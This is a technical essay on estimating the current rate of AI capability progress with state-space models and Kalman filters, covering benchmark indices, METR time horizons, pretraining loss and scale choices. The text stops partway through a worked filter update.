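# Nowcasting the rate of AI progress with state-space and dynamic factor models

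## What nowcasting is and why the rate of AI progress needs it

Nowcasting means estimating the current value of a quantity before the data needed to measure it are complete. Economists borrowed the term from meteorology in 2008 and applied it to gross domestic product (GDP), a country's total output, which statistical agencies publish weeks after the quarter ends. A GDP nowcast uses figures that come out sooner, such as factory output, retail sales and surveys of firms, and changes as each new figure arrives.

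AI progress poses a similar problem. Developers release models at irregular intervals, testers score them on shifting sets of benchmarks (standard tests), and every score carries some error. Observers most want to know whether progress is speeding up, and early enough to act. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to answer this question for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) followed eleven weeks of investigation. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, quotes the central finding that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown at an estimated 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most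 informative, so outsiders have to take much of METR's wider judgement on trust.

Forecasts of AI progress can depend heavily on such a number. Globaia, a website that charts published data on AI, reports that three months before METR's finding, even the most bullish of the AI Futures Project's six forecasters gave a pace this fast less than a 4% chance. After they added the finding to their model, all six expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If the pace stays at double, 2027 will bring about two years of progress at the old speed. If each gain speeds up the next, their model predicts four to five years of progress.

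By METR's dating, this estimate came out thirteen months after the speed-up began. Earlier estimates varied widely, and a small example shows why.

### Level, rate and acceleration

Suppose an index of the best available AI model's capability has true values of 140, 144, 148, 152 and 156 in five consecutive quarters. The level at the end is 156. The rate is the rise per unit of time, here 4 points a quarter or 16 points a year. The acceleration is the change in the rate, here zero.

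If the next two true values are 162 and 168, the rate has accelerated to 24 points a year. If they are 162 and 166, the level has jumped once, by 2 points above its old path, and the rate has returned to 16 points a year. Even with perfect measurement, nobody can tell the two cases apart from the first value alone.

Measurement is not perfect, though. Add errors of +1, −1, +2, −1 and +2 to the first five values, and compute the rate each time from the two latest readings:

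| Quarter | True level | Reading | Rate from the last two readings (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 141 | – |
| 2 | 144 | 143 | 8 |
| 3 | 148 | 150 | 28 |
| 4 | 152 | 151 | 4 |
| 5 | 156 | 158 | 28 |

The true rate was 16 throughout. An analyst who looked only at the two latest readings would have reported almost no progress in the fourth quarter and a sevenfold speed-up in the fifth.

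If each reading has an independent error with standard deviation σ, and the readings lie Δ years apart, then the standard error of the two-point rate is

√2 × σ / Δ

With σ at 1.5 points and Δ at a quarter of a year, this comes to about 8.5 points a year, more than half the rate. With a gap of one month, it is about 25 points a year. More frequent releases therefore make the two-point rate less precise. The same problem occurs with psychological questionnaires. Hamaker and Berkhout (2025), in *Kalman filter*, warn against reading shifts in a person's mood from the raw difference between two days' scores, because the difference contains the error in both scores.

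A straight line fitted to all five readings does much better than a slope from two points, which reacts to every error. Least squares gives 16.8 points a year, with a standard error of about 1.9. But the line averages over the whole year, so it hardly reacts to recent changes. If the true rate had risen to 24 points a year in the last quarter, making the final reading 160, the fitted slope would have risen from 16.8 to 18.4, which is one fifth of the real change.

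Real data behave in much the same way. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, gives each model one score estimated from many benchmarks, and Anthropic computes its own version. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay on the jump that came with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, reports that when Anthropic fitted two straight lines to its scores, the estimated speed-up depended on where it placed the break between them. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the break at the next model, Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. The 67.4 estimate depends largely on two models released two months apart.

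Single scores can be very uncertain too. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, twice the previous leader's figure, but with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). That interval spans 3.7 doublings, or about sixteen months of progress at the 129-day doubling time that Globaia gives for METR's trend since 2023. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, reports that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

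### How economists met the problem

Macroeconomists have the same problem with output. *Lessons from Nowcasting GDP across the World* (Cascaldi-Garcia, Luciani and Modugno, 2023) reports that the first official GDP figure comes out about four weeks after the quarter ends in the United States and the United Kingdom, six weeks after in Japan, and eight in Canada. US output from early January therefore enters the national accounts at the end of April, and the statistical agency then revises the figure as more complete data arrive. Monthly data on jobs, industrial production, trade and housing come out well before the first GDP figure.

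For a long time, central banks combined these numbers using judgement and bridge equations, which are small regressions that predict GDP from one or a few monthly indicators. This approach needs a different equation for each pattern of missing data. It also cannot separate the surprising part of a new release from the part that earlier data already implied, so forecasters cannot properly explain why they changed an estimate.

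Another line of work tried to measure the state of the economy as a whole. *Designing a Nowcasting Model for GDP Growth* (van Rooijen, van Dijk and de Winter, 2025) traces it to the business-cycle studies of Arthur Burns and his co-author in 1946. In 1977 John Geweke, and separately Thomas Sargent and Christopher Sims, developed models in which many economic series move together because they share a few hidden factors. James Stock and Mark Watson used this idea to build an index, in a working paper of 1988 and an article of 1989. The official American coincident index was then a weighted average of four monthly series that rise and fall with the business cycle. Stock and Watson treated the state of the economy as a hidden variable behind four such series and estimated it statistically. They also built a leading index, which forecast how much their coincident index would grow over the next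 six months.

Several regional Federal Reserve banks now publish indices of this kind. The Chicago bank's index combines 85 monthly series into one number, where zero means growth at the long-run average. The Philadelphia bank publishes a daily index. *A New “Big Data” Index of U.S. Economic Activity* (2019), also from the Chicago bank, extends the approach to 500 series going back to 1960.

Domenico Giannone, Lucrezia Reichlin and David Small brought the two lines together in 2008. Their model extracted a few common factors from a large set of monthly data, updated them as new figures came in, and used them in an equation for GDP. In 2014, Marta Bańbura and Michele Modugno showed how to do all of this in one model that handles any pattern of missing data and traces each change in the nowcast to the data releases that caused it. Almost every central bank now has a nowcasting model, according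 to Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues, and the Federal Reserve banks of Atlanta, Cleveland and New York publish their results regularly. Van Rooijen and colleagues at the Dutch central bank say the European Central Bank and the New York Fed use the dynamic factor model.

### The models in words

All of this relies on the state-space model, which has two equations. The transition equation describes how hidden quantities change from one date to the next. For AI progress, these would be the level of capability and the latent rate, which is how fast that level is rising. Next quarter's level is this quarter's level plus a quarter of the yearly rate, and next quarter's rate is this quarter's rate plus a small random change. The measurement equation describes how the observations depend on the hidden quantities. In the simplest case, each observation is the level plus an error.

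The Kalman filter estimates the hidden quantities from the readings, repeating the same steps at every date. Rudolf Kalman published it in 1960, and engineers used it to track the Apollo spacecraft. Suppose that after the fifth quarter of the example, the filter estimates the level at 156 and the rate at 16 points a year. It then predicts a reading of 160 for the sixth quarter. The actual reading is 164, which is 4 points higher than predicted. This difference is called the innovation, and the filter adds a share of it, called the gain, to each estimate. With made-up gains of 0.5 for the level and 0.4 for the rate, the level estimate becomes 162 and the rate estimate 17.6.

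The analyst computes every gain from assumptions about how noisy the readings are and how much the rate can drift. More precise readings get larger gains, whereas the two-point rate and the straight line don't weight readings by precision. When no reading arrives, the prediction becomes the new estimate and its margin of error widens.

For any given date, the filter uses only the data available by then. A smoother re-estimates past dates using later data as well. Its estimates of the past are better, but nobody could have made them at the time, so they don't show how early a nowcast would have caught a change.

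A dynamic factor model is a state-space model for many series at once. Each series equals a common factor times a loading, which measures how strongly the series responds to the factor, plus its own noise. Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues explain that this works for economies because economic series move strongly together and because booms and busts last for some time. One common factor has been enough in most GDP applications.

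The first of these regularities holds in part for AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the work behind the ECI, found that a single capability score per model predicts the logarithm of METR's time horizon with an R² of 0.85. But Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall score implied, and worse on one that involves images. The second regularity is harder to judge, because the usable record of AI scores covers only a few years and perhaps one change of pace.

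### The missing target series

Forecasters can check a GDP nowcast against the official figure within weeks. Van Rooijen and colleagues estimated 360 versions of their model and collected 123,192 forecast errors for the years 2013 to 2023, which was possible because Statistics Netherlands eventually published a figure for every quarter. They found that using several factors, few lags, and a medium-sized dataset that includes surveys improved accuracy.

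Nobody can repeat this exercise for AI capability, because no agency will ever publish the true capability of the best models in the third quarter of 2026, let alone its rate of growth. GDP is also an estimate and changes with every revision, but forecasters have agreed to use it to settle their disputes. AI has no equally accepted measure. The ECI cannot serve as one, since Epoch AI recomputes the whole index as it adds models and benchmarks, which changes old scores.

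Indices of economic activity are a closer precedent for nowcasting AI progress than GDP nowcasts are, because they too estimate something no agency publishes. Economists can still check these indices against official recession dates, and the 500-series index matches the American ones with 99 percent accuracy. It also uses GDP growth inside the model, to keep movements peculiar to one group of series from being mistaken for movements of the whole economy. A limitation of this method, according to the article on the “Big Data” index, is that a suitable target must be known beforehand. A nowcast of AI progress has no such target, so if half of its benchmarks test coding, its common factor may mostly reflect progress in coding.

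The gap has already led to a dispute that no one can resolve. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd asks whether Mythos Preview broke the trend. Outside estimates on Epoch's index put the model on trend, while Anthropic's version showed about six months of progress in two months. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks (those in which the model acts on its own over many steps). He would watch that index most closely because he thinks those skills matter more for AI speeding up its own development. This is a reasonable argument about what to measure, but it doesn't establish which index has the rate right.

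### What exists for AI

Analysts of AI progress have so far worked in two steps. They build a static index, which scores each model without regard to its date, and then fit a trend line to the finished scores. Ho and colleagues estimated capabilities from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, then fitted a line with one bend. The slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year in April 2024, a factor of 1.95. Leaving time out of the index keeps assumptions about growth out of the scores, but the second step is weak. On simulated data without any acceleration, the procedure raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and Ho and colleagues call their detection method ad hoc and recommend looking to the time-series literature. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves on four finished series by how well they predict later scores, and finds acceleration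 in three of the four. It fits the curves by unweighted least squares, so a very uncertain score counts as much as a precise one. METR's factor of 1.9 also compares two slopes, about 15 and about 29 points a year, and Globaia reports that it falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) uses a static index for a different purpose, estimating one capability number per model in order to adjust the prices of AI services for quality.

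No one appears to have published a state-space or dynamic factor nowcast of AI progress (searches in late 2026 found none), so anyone building one has to adapt the method from macroeconomics. The nearest match, *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026), uses a Kalman filter to estimate a level and a rate, as such a nowcast would. But it is about the reliability of an individual AI agent in operation, and the rate it estimates is how fast that agent is getting worse.

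## Choosing the series and the scale

The quality of a nowcast of AI progress depends on its input data, so anyone building one first has to decide what to measure and on what scale. Five kinds of series are available.

| Series | What it measures | New values | Scale to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | A model's overall performance on benchmarks | With most major releases | Index points |
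| METR time horizon | Length of task a model completes half the time | Irregular, selected models only | Logarithm of the horizon |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Computation needed to train a model of fixed capability | Occasional studies | Logarithm of the computation |
| Pretraining log-perplexity | How well a model predicts unseen text | When a company chooses to publish | The loss itself, or bits per byte |
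| Research automation | How much of its own research a laboratory hands to AI | Monthly at best | Logit of the success rate |

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Benchmarks wear out quickly. Older models score close to zero on a new test, and within months the best models may answer nearly all of it, so no single test covers more than a short stretch of progress. The ECI joins many tests by estimating how capable each model is and how hard each test is at the same time. Ho and colleagues, whose method Epoch AI uses for the index, assume that

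score = σ(α × (C − D)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is larger when the benchmark's questions are similarly hard. The sigmoid σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

For a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.0 and a slope of 4, the equation predicts scores of 17% for GPT-4, 75% for o1 and 93% for GPT-5, whose estimated capabilities are 1.60, 2.28 and 2.65. Capability rises by 0.39 units a year between GPT-4 and o1, and faster, by 0.58 units a year, between o1 and GPT-5. Growth in the score still slows from 33 percentage points a year to 28, but only because the score is approaching its maximum of 100%.

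The logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), undoes the sigmoid. The logit of a score p equals α × (C − D), which rises linearly with capability, so an analyst working with a single benchmark should give the filter logits instead of percentages. But logits magnify errors in scores near 0% or 100%. An error of two percentage points moves the logit by 0.08 at a score of 50% and by 0.42 at 95%. On the made-up benchmark, these errors equal two and ten weeks of progress, respectively, at the 0.55 units a year that Ho and colleagues estimate for the frontier. Scores on four-option multiple-choice tests need a correction for guessing before the logit is taken, because guessing alone scores 25%.

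Even after dropping models with three or fewer results, Ho and colleagues had scores for only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They used least squares to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimize the squared gaps between actual and predicted scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. This alone doesn't give a unique answer, because adding 5 to every capability and difficulty leaves all predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all while halving the slopes. They therefore fixed one benchmark, WinoGrande, at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

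The published index uses a scale that is easier to read. Epoch AI's table lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at exactly 130 and GPT-5 at exactly 150, both without an error interval, so these two models appear to fix the scale. They are 0.84 units apart on the original scale, so one unit is about 24 points. The rate of 0.55 units a year therefore equals 13 points a year, close to the 14 points a year that Epoch AI gives for the frontier since September 2024.

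Between September 2024 and June 2026, thirteen models set records among reasoning models (those that work through a problem before answering), an average of one every 53 days. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is 153.3 to 156.6, which implies a standard deviation of about 1 point, or four weeks of progress. For Claude Fable 5, which set the June 2026 record, the standard deviation is about 2 points, or seven weeks. Intervals generally widen with distance from the fixed models, so part of the error in the newest scores probably comes from the whole scale being stretched, which affects neighbouring models alike.

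The choice of benchmarks matters too. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without adding information.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizon replaces estimated difficulty with human working time. METR's original study joined three sets of tasks, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes. The easiest were 66 fragments of software work that take a developer between 1 and 30 seconds, and the hardest included research problems on which most experts make progress in eight hours. METR runs a model on all the tasks and fits a curve to its successes:

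P(success) = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here t is the time a human needs, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. At t = h the bracket is zero, so the model succeeds half the time. This is the ECI equation with ln h as the capability and ln t as the difficulty, except that the difficulties come from timing people on the tasks.

Suppose the fit gives a horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.8. The model then succeeds on 88% of one-hour tasks and 25% of 48-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 0.8, or 12 × e^(−1.386/0.8) ≈ 2.1 hours. If the suite has hardly any tasks longer than 12 hours, there is almost no data to fit the right half of the curve. Lee attributes the very wide interval for Opus 4.6, which solved some of METR's hardest tasks, to this shortage of long tasks. If it is a 95% interval, its width implies a standard deviation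 of about 0.95 doublings, or roughly four months of progress, compared with less than four weeks for the same model on the ECI.

METR changed the test in November 2026. The update, by Kinniment and colleagues, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The longer tasks should reduce uncertainty at the upper end of the curve. But METR estimated how long people would take on them rather than measuring it, so an error in those estimates would shift all the recent horizons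 together.

Models did much worse on tasks where no program can check the answer. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. The horizon therefore tracks progress on checkable work, mostly software. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's unrealistic tasks and its small, biased sample of human testers leave the measure with almost no meaning. That conclusion is too strong if the horizon is used only to estimate the rate of progress. If METR's testers were all half as fast as typical professionals, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the growth rate would be unaffected. Errors that grow with the length of the task would distort the rate, and those are harder to rule out.

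### From capability to horizon

Ho and colleagues fitted a line between their capability scores and the logarithm of the horizon, using about 60% of the models METR had tested and keeping the rest to check the fit. The result is

h = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

with h in minutes. GPT-4's capability of 1.60 gives 3.8 minutes and GPT-5's 2.65 gives 181 minutes, close to the 4 minutes and 3 hours that Lee reports.

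If C rises by 0.55 in a year, the horizon grows by a factor of

exp(3.69 × 0.55) = exp(2.03) ≈ 7.6

The constant −4.58 doesn't affect the doubling time, because it shifts the whole curve without changing its growth. The doubling time is ln 2 / 2.03 = 0.34 years, or about 4.1 months. The paper's main text gives about five months, but a footnote gives four. Five months would match the low end of the 95% interval for the growth rate, 0.45 to 0.67 units a year; the high end gives 3.4 months.

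Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses a rule of thumb that about five ECI points double the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, which is close to the first method's result.

### Algorithmic efficiency

Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less computation. To measure the gain, Ho and colleagues write

C = k × ln F + b

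where F is the number of calculations used in training, k is the benefit of extra computation and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimate k within three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because the models in a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. The average is 0.168. Among frontier models b rises by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year.

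This series is too uncertain to be much use in a nowcast. The three families give values of k between 0.12 and 0.20. With b rising at the same speed, the lowest value implies a yearly factor of 12 and the highest implies 4.4. Ho and colleagues' full range runs from 1, which means no progress, to 50. The calculation also needs training figures that leading companies rarely disclose. Because it starts from C, every error in the capability scores carries over, and a model that used both series would partly count the same evidence twice.

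### Pretraining loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should compare models by log-perplexity, a measure that needs no benchmark, and use it to set shared safety standards. The figures are for base models, which have been pretrained to predict text but have had none of the later training that makes them useful assistants.

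Log-perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and lower values are better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, calculates it from the probability the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. Log-perplexity is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. If a model gave the right tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2, its log-perplexity would be (0.69 + 0.22 + 1.61) / 3 = 0.84.

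OpenAI scored 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 on, against a fixed set of its own unpublished code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the scores and found that log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

Analysts score every model on the same text, so much of the sampling error should cancel when they compare two models. The bigger problem is that log-perplexity misses gains from later stages of training and from reasoning. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, although the two models are almost three years apart. Over those years the time horizon rose from 4 minutes to about 6 hours and the ECI rose by 27 points, and nearly all of that progress came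 from later training and reasoning.

A change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, can also distort the loss. OpenAI switched to a different one with GPT-4o, and thezvi reports a concern that the chart may not correct for it. With longer tokens, a model makes fewer but harder predictions, so its average loss per token rises even if it predicts the text equally well. If the new tokens are longer and the chart doesn't correct for them, it understates progress in the slow period and exaggerates the later speed-up. Bits per byte, which is the loss divided by ln 2 and by the average number of bytes in a token, avoids this problem. For example, a loss of 0.80 is 0.289 bits per byte with four-byte tokens and 0.262 with tokens of 4.4 bytes.

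Microsoft has since scored its MAI-2 base model at 0.819 on OpenAI's test set with the same tokenizer. So a series across companies is possible if they share a test set.

### Research automation inside laboratories

Laboratories also measure how much of their own research AI does. The measures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) include agent use, how researchers spend their time, lines of code changed and experiments run. The success rate of OpenAI's agents on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, an increase of 1.05 logits in seven months, or 1.8 a year.

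Monthly figures suit a nowcast, and automation might be a leading indicator of capability if it speeds up research. But counts of code and experiments also rise when a company hires people, buys computers or tells staff to use agents more. Companies also choose which figures to release and can revise their methods, as OpenAI did between September and November. Success rates on tasks of a fixed length are the most useful of these measures because they depend least on how much work is done.

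Opinion polls are the least useful series. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic employees, in informal polls, estimated that the latest model sped them up by a factor of up to twelve. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

### Acceleration depends on the scale

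A sceptic can object that acceleration belongs to the scale and not to AI. Let x be capability on one scale, and let y = g(x) be a new scale on which better models still get higher numbers. Then

y′ = g′(x) × x′

y″ = g′(x) × x″ + g″(x) × (x′)²

The first line poses no problem because g′ is positive, so a rising series rises on both scales. The second line does, because g″, the curvature of the new scale, adds or removes acceleration. Only a straight-line rescaling, such as the conversion from Ho and colleagues' units to ECI points, has no curvature.

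Lee's horizon figures show how much this can matter. The horizon is 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The last column of the table is the logarithm of the number of doublings above one minute.

| Period | Hours per year | Doublings per year | Log-doublings per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to o1 | 0.34 | 1.9 | 0.56 |
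| o1 to GPT-5 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 | 18 | 4.0 | 0.47 |

Progress became 53 times faster when measured in hours and about twice as fast when measured in doublings, but it slowed down when measured in log-doublings. All three columns rank the four models in the same order.

Progress also looks perfectly steady if each horizon is scored by the number of years after GPT-4 at which a model reached it (0, 1.76, 2.40 and 2.90). On this scale, progress is one unit a year by construction. Nobody would choose this scale, but the horizons alone do not rule it out.

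The ECI has the same weakness. Two fixed models set the zero and the size of a point, but the shape of the scale comes from the assumption that scores follow a sigmoid in C. If an analyst replaced C with e^C and adjusted the curve to match, every predicted score would stay the same, but steady progress would appear as exponential growth.

### Three replies

One answer is to report ratios, such as METR's factor of 1.9 for Anthropic, because the size of an index point cancels. But the ratio still depends on the shape of the scale. In the table, the ratio of the last period to the first is 53 in hours, 2.1 in doublings and 0.86 in log-doublings.

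A ratio also depends on the baseline. The last period is only 1.2 times as fast as the middle one in doublings. Infobae reports that METR warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a normal pace were 20 points a year instead of 15, METR's factor would be 1.45. Ratios are still worth reporting because they let people compare series in different units, but they need a stated scale and baseline.

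An acceleration that appears on several independently built scales is unlikely to be an accident of one of them. The ECI and the logarithm of the horizon agree closely, but they are not very independent, because both rest on sigmoid curves and well-defined tests, and developers may train for the skills that such tests measure. Epoch AI found that a single straight line, with no acceleration, fits an index built from the WeirdML V2 benchmark. It suggests this may be because models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on.

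Pretraining loss and the ECI show speed-ups at different times. The ECI frontier sped up in 2024, when OpenAI's log-perplexity was almost flat. Log-perplexity began to fall quickly in February 2026, but Epoch AI describes the ECI frontier as advancing in a straight line from September 2024. Training after pretraining might have driven the first speed-up, with pretraining now driving a second that benchmarks don't yet show. The difference could also be an artefact of one company's small test set, as Toby Ord suspects, according to thezvi. Either way, agreement between scales is weaker support than it first appears.

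The last reply is to tie the scale to something outside the tests. Naam tries this with records of real work at AI companies. At Google, agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about nine minutes. At OpenAI, the figure is about 16 minutes after Naam adjusts for faulty tasks and tools. Estimates based on ECI scores are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI.

A constant gap of this kind would distort the level but not the growth rate, since multiplying every horizon by 33 adds the same number to every logarithm. Part of the gap also comes from the choice of human baseline, because METR times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist in the relevant field may be up to ten times faster. More seriously, the gap is growing, because OpenAI's real-work horizon lengthened much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implied. If that continues,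 benchmarks overstate the growth rate as well, but the evidence so far is a few months of data from one company.

One value of log-perplexity has also been linked to a specific capability. Pachocki reports that OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematical results after an upgrade to a log-perplexity of about 0.76. thezvi replies that everything was improving at the time, so the timing does not show that the lower loss caused the results. One threshold is also not enough to establish whether equal steps on the scale represent equal progress.

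Together, the replies make the objection manageable, though none removes it. ECI points and the logarithm of the time horizon are sensible defaults because equal steps on either scale correspond, at least approximately, to equal proportional gains in task length. Analysts should fix the scale before they look at the latest data, then repeat the estimate on a second scale with a different curvature. They should not count an acceleration as a finding if it appears only when the horizon is measured in hours.

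### Record-setters or all models

An analyst also has to decide which models to include. Epoch AI's table lists twelve new models for July 2026, with scores from 145 to 162, and none set a record. Many were small, cheap versions of larger ones. A trend fitted to all models therefore reflects both technical progress and companies' decisions about what to sell. If companies released more small models next year, the average could stall while the best models continued to improve.

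Ho and colleagues estimate their 0.55 units a year using only models that set a record, which makes sense for studying the frontier. But the running maximum, the highest score so far, is biased upward as a measure of the best capability so far. Every score contains an error, and a model is more likely to set a record when its error is positive.

Four models from April to July 2026 show the size of the problem. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 all scored between 161.1 and 162.5, and their intervals imply standard deviations of about 1.8 points. If all four were equally capable and their errors were independent, the highest score would on average be 1.03 standard deviations too high. That is 1.9 points, or seven weeks of progress. Shared errors would make this bias smaller.

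The running maximum's bias distorts the rate because it grows with the number of close competitors. If one model led alone at the start of a year and four were level at the end, the running maximum would rise an extra 1.9 points, and a true rate of 14 points a year would appear to be about 16. Larger errors in the newest scores also inflate the rate. And because a maximum never falls, one score that is too high by chance can hide the next real gains and make progress appear to stop.

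With log-perplexity, where lower is better, the choice between a series of records and the full series could even change the date of the speed-up. According to thezvi, GPT-5.5 scored about the same as the much larger GPT-4.5, released fourteen months earlier. A series of records would therefore have barely moved between the two, while the full series includes the weaker models released in between.

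Unreleased models raise a similar difficulty. Infobae reports that METR's factor of 1.9 is higher than Anthropic's earlier figure of 1.7 because METR included models that Anthropic had not yet released. thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that without these models, the data could be read as a single jump at Mythos. That is a fair reason to include them if the analyst dates all models by the same event. If internal models are three months ahead of public ones and scores rise by 15 points a year, internal models would score almost 4 points higher on the same day. Adding them only at the end of the series would then make growth appear faster.

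dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted Anthropic's index with public models only, with Opus models only, and with the largest model family of each period. A jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier slope also matched the data quite well. The quick replots are no substitute for a proper statistical comparison, but they show that the answer depends partly on which models count.

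A better approach keeps the near misses and models the gap explicitly:

score = frontier − shortfall + error

The frontier is the hidden level that the filter tracks, and the shortfall is zero or positive. Economists use equations like this to estimate how far firms fall short of best practice. With this equation, a strong model that just misses the record still helps estimate the frontier, and a lucky record is no longer taken as the frontier's exact level. The equation also requires an assumption about how large shortfalls usually are.

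A simpler option is to choose models by a rule that doesn't depend on their scores, such as including every new flagship from a fixed list of companies. This avoids selecting for lucky scores, but the series then describes typical flagships and will usually sit slightly below the frontier.

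## Estimating a level and a rate from one series

An analyst can estimate both a level and a rate from a single series of scores if they specify how each can change from one score to the next. The simplest model that does this is the local linear trend model, which describes progress as a straight line whose slope can drift, so the line holds only locally.

### The local linear trend model

Let L be the level of frontier capability and r the latent rate in points a year. Over a gap of Δ years,

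L(t + Δ) = L(t) + Δ × r(t) + level shock

r(t + Δ) = r(t) + rate shock

score = L + measurement error

The second line makes the rate a random walk, so the best guess for its next value is its present value. Tests measure only the level, so the filter must infer the rate from how the level changes. The textbook chapter *State Space Models* uses the same setup to track a spacecraft, with position and velocity as the hidden state and instruments that measure only position, with noise.

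Because releases are irregular, the size of the shocks has to depend on the gap. The two shocks have the covariance matrix

q × [Δ³/3, Δ²/2; Δ²/2, Δ]

where the semicolon separates the rows and q is the rate-shock variance per year. The bottom-right entry, qΔ, is the variance of the change in the rate. With q = 25, the rate typically drifts by √25 = 5 points a year over twelve months, and by about 2.7 over 103 days.

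The other entries depend on when the rate changes between releases. Suppose the rate rises by 2 points a year. If 90 days remain until the next release, the rise adds 0.49 points to the level by then, and if 30 days remain, it adds only 0.16. A rate shock with s years remaining moves the level by s times the size of the shock. Integrating s² from 0 to Δ gives the level's variance, Δ³/3, and integrating s gives the covariance, Δ²/2. The level shock is the accumulated effect of changes in the rate. Many textbook versions add a separate shock to the level, which matters if capability can jump without a change in the rate.

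With this matrix, two empty steps of 50 days give exactly the same result as one step of 100 days. In a simpler version that puts qΔ on the rate and nothing on the level, the result depends on how many steps the analyst divides the gap into. Hamaker and Berkhout describe handling uneven data by inserting missing observations until the dates are roughly evenly spaced, but the matrix above makes that unnecessary.

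### One update, step by step

The example starts from GPT-5, which was released on August 7, 2025 and has an ECI score of 150.0. All scores come from the vintage of the index that Epoch AI published with an analysis of GPT-4's long lead. The starting rate is 15 points a year because Epoch AI estimates that the frontier rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, up from about 8 before.

The starting standard deviations are 1.5 points for the level and 3 points a year for the rate, and their errors are uncorrelated. GPT-5 scores 150 by definition, but the level is still uncertain because a release can lie above or below the smooth path of the frontier. Measurement noise also has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so its variance R is 2.25. The rate-shock variance q is 25. These noise settings are illustrative, and nobody has estimated them from the ECI.

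The next record in the example is Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.43 on November 18, 103 days later. The gap Δ is 103/365 = 0.282 years. Below, V_L and V_r are the variances of the errors in the level and the rate, C is their covariance, and a raised minus sign marks a prediction made before the new score arrives.

**Predict.** The level grows by the rate, and the rate stays where it was:

L⁻ = L + Δr = 150 + 0.282 × 15 = 154.23

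r⁻ = r = 15

The uncertainty grows:

V_L⁻ = V_L + 2ΔC + Δ²V_r + qΔ³/3 = 2.25 + 0 + 0.72 + 0.19 = 3.15

C⁻ = C + ΔV_r + qΔ²/2 = 0 + 2.54 + 1.00 = 3.54

V_r⁻ = V_r + qΔ = 9 + 7.05 = 16.05

The covariance started at zero and is now positive. If the true rate was higher than 15, the true level has also risen more than predicted, so the errors in the two estimates tend to have the same sign. A score can change the estimate of the rate only because of this covariance.

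**Compute the innovation.** The score is 153.43 − 154.23 = −0.80 points away from the prediction. Its expected variance is

S = V_L⁻ + R = 3.15 + 2.25 = 5.40

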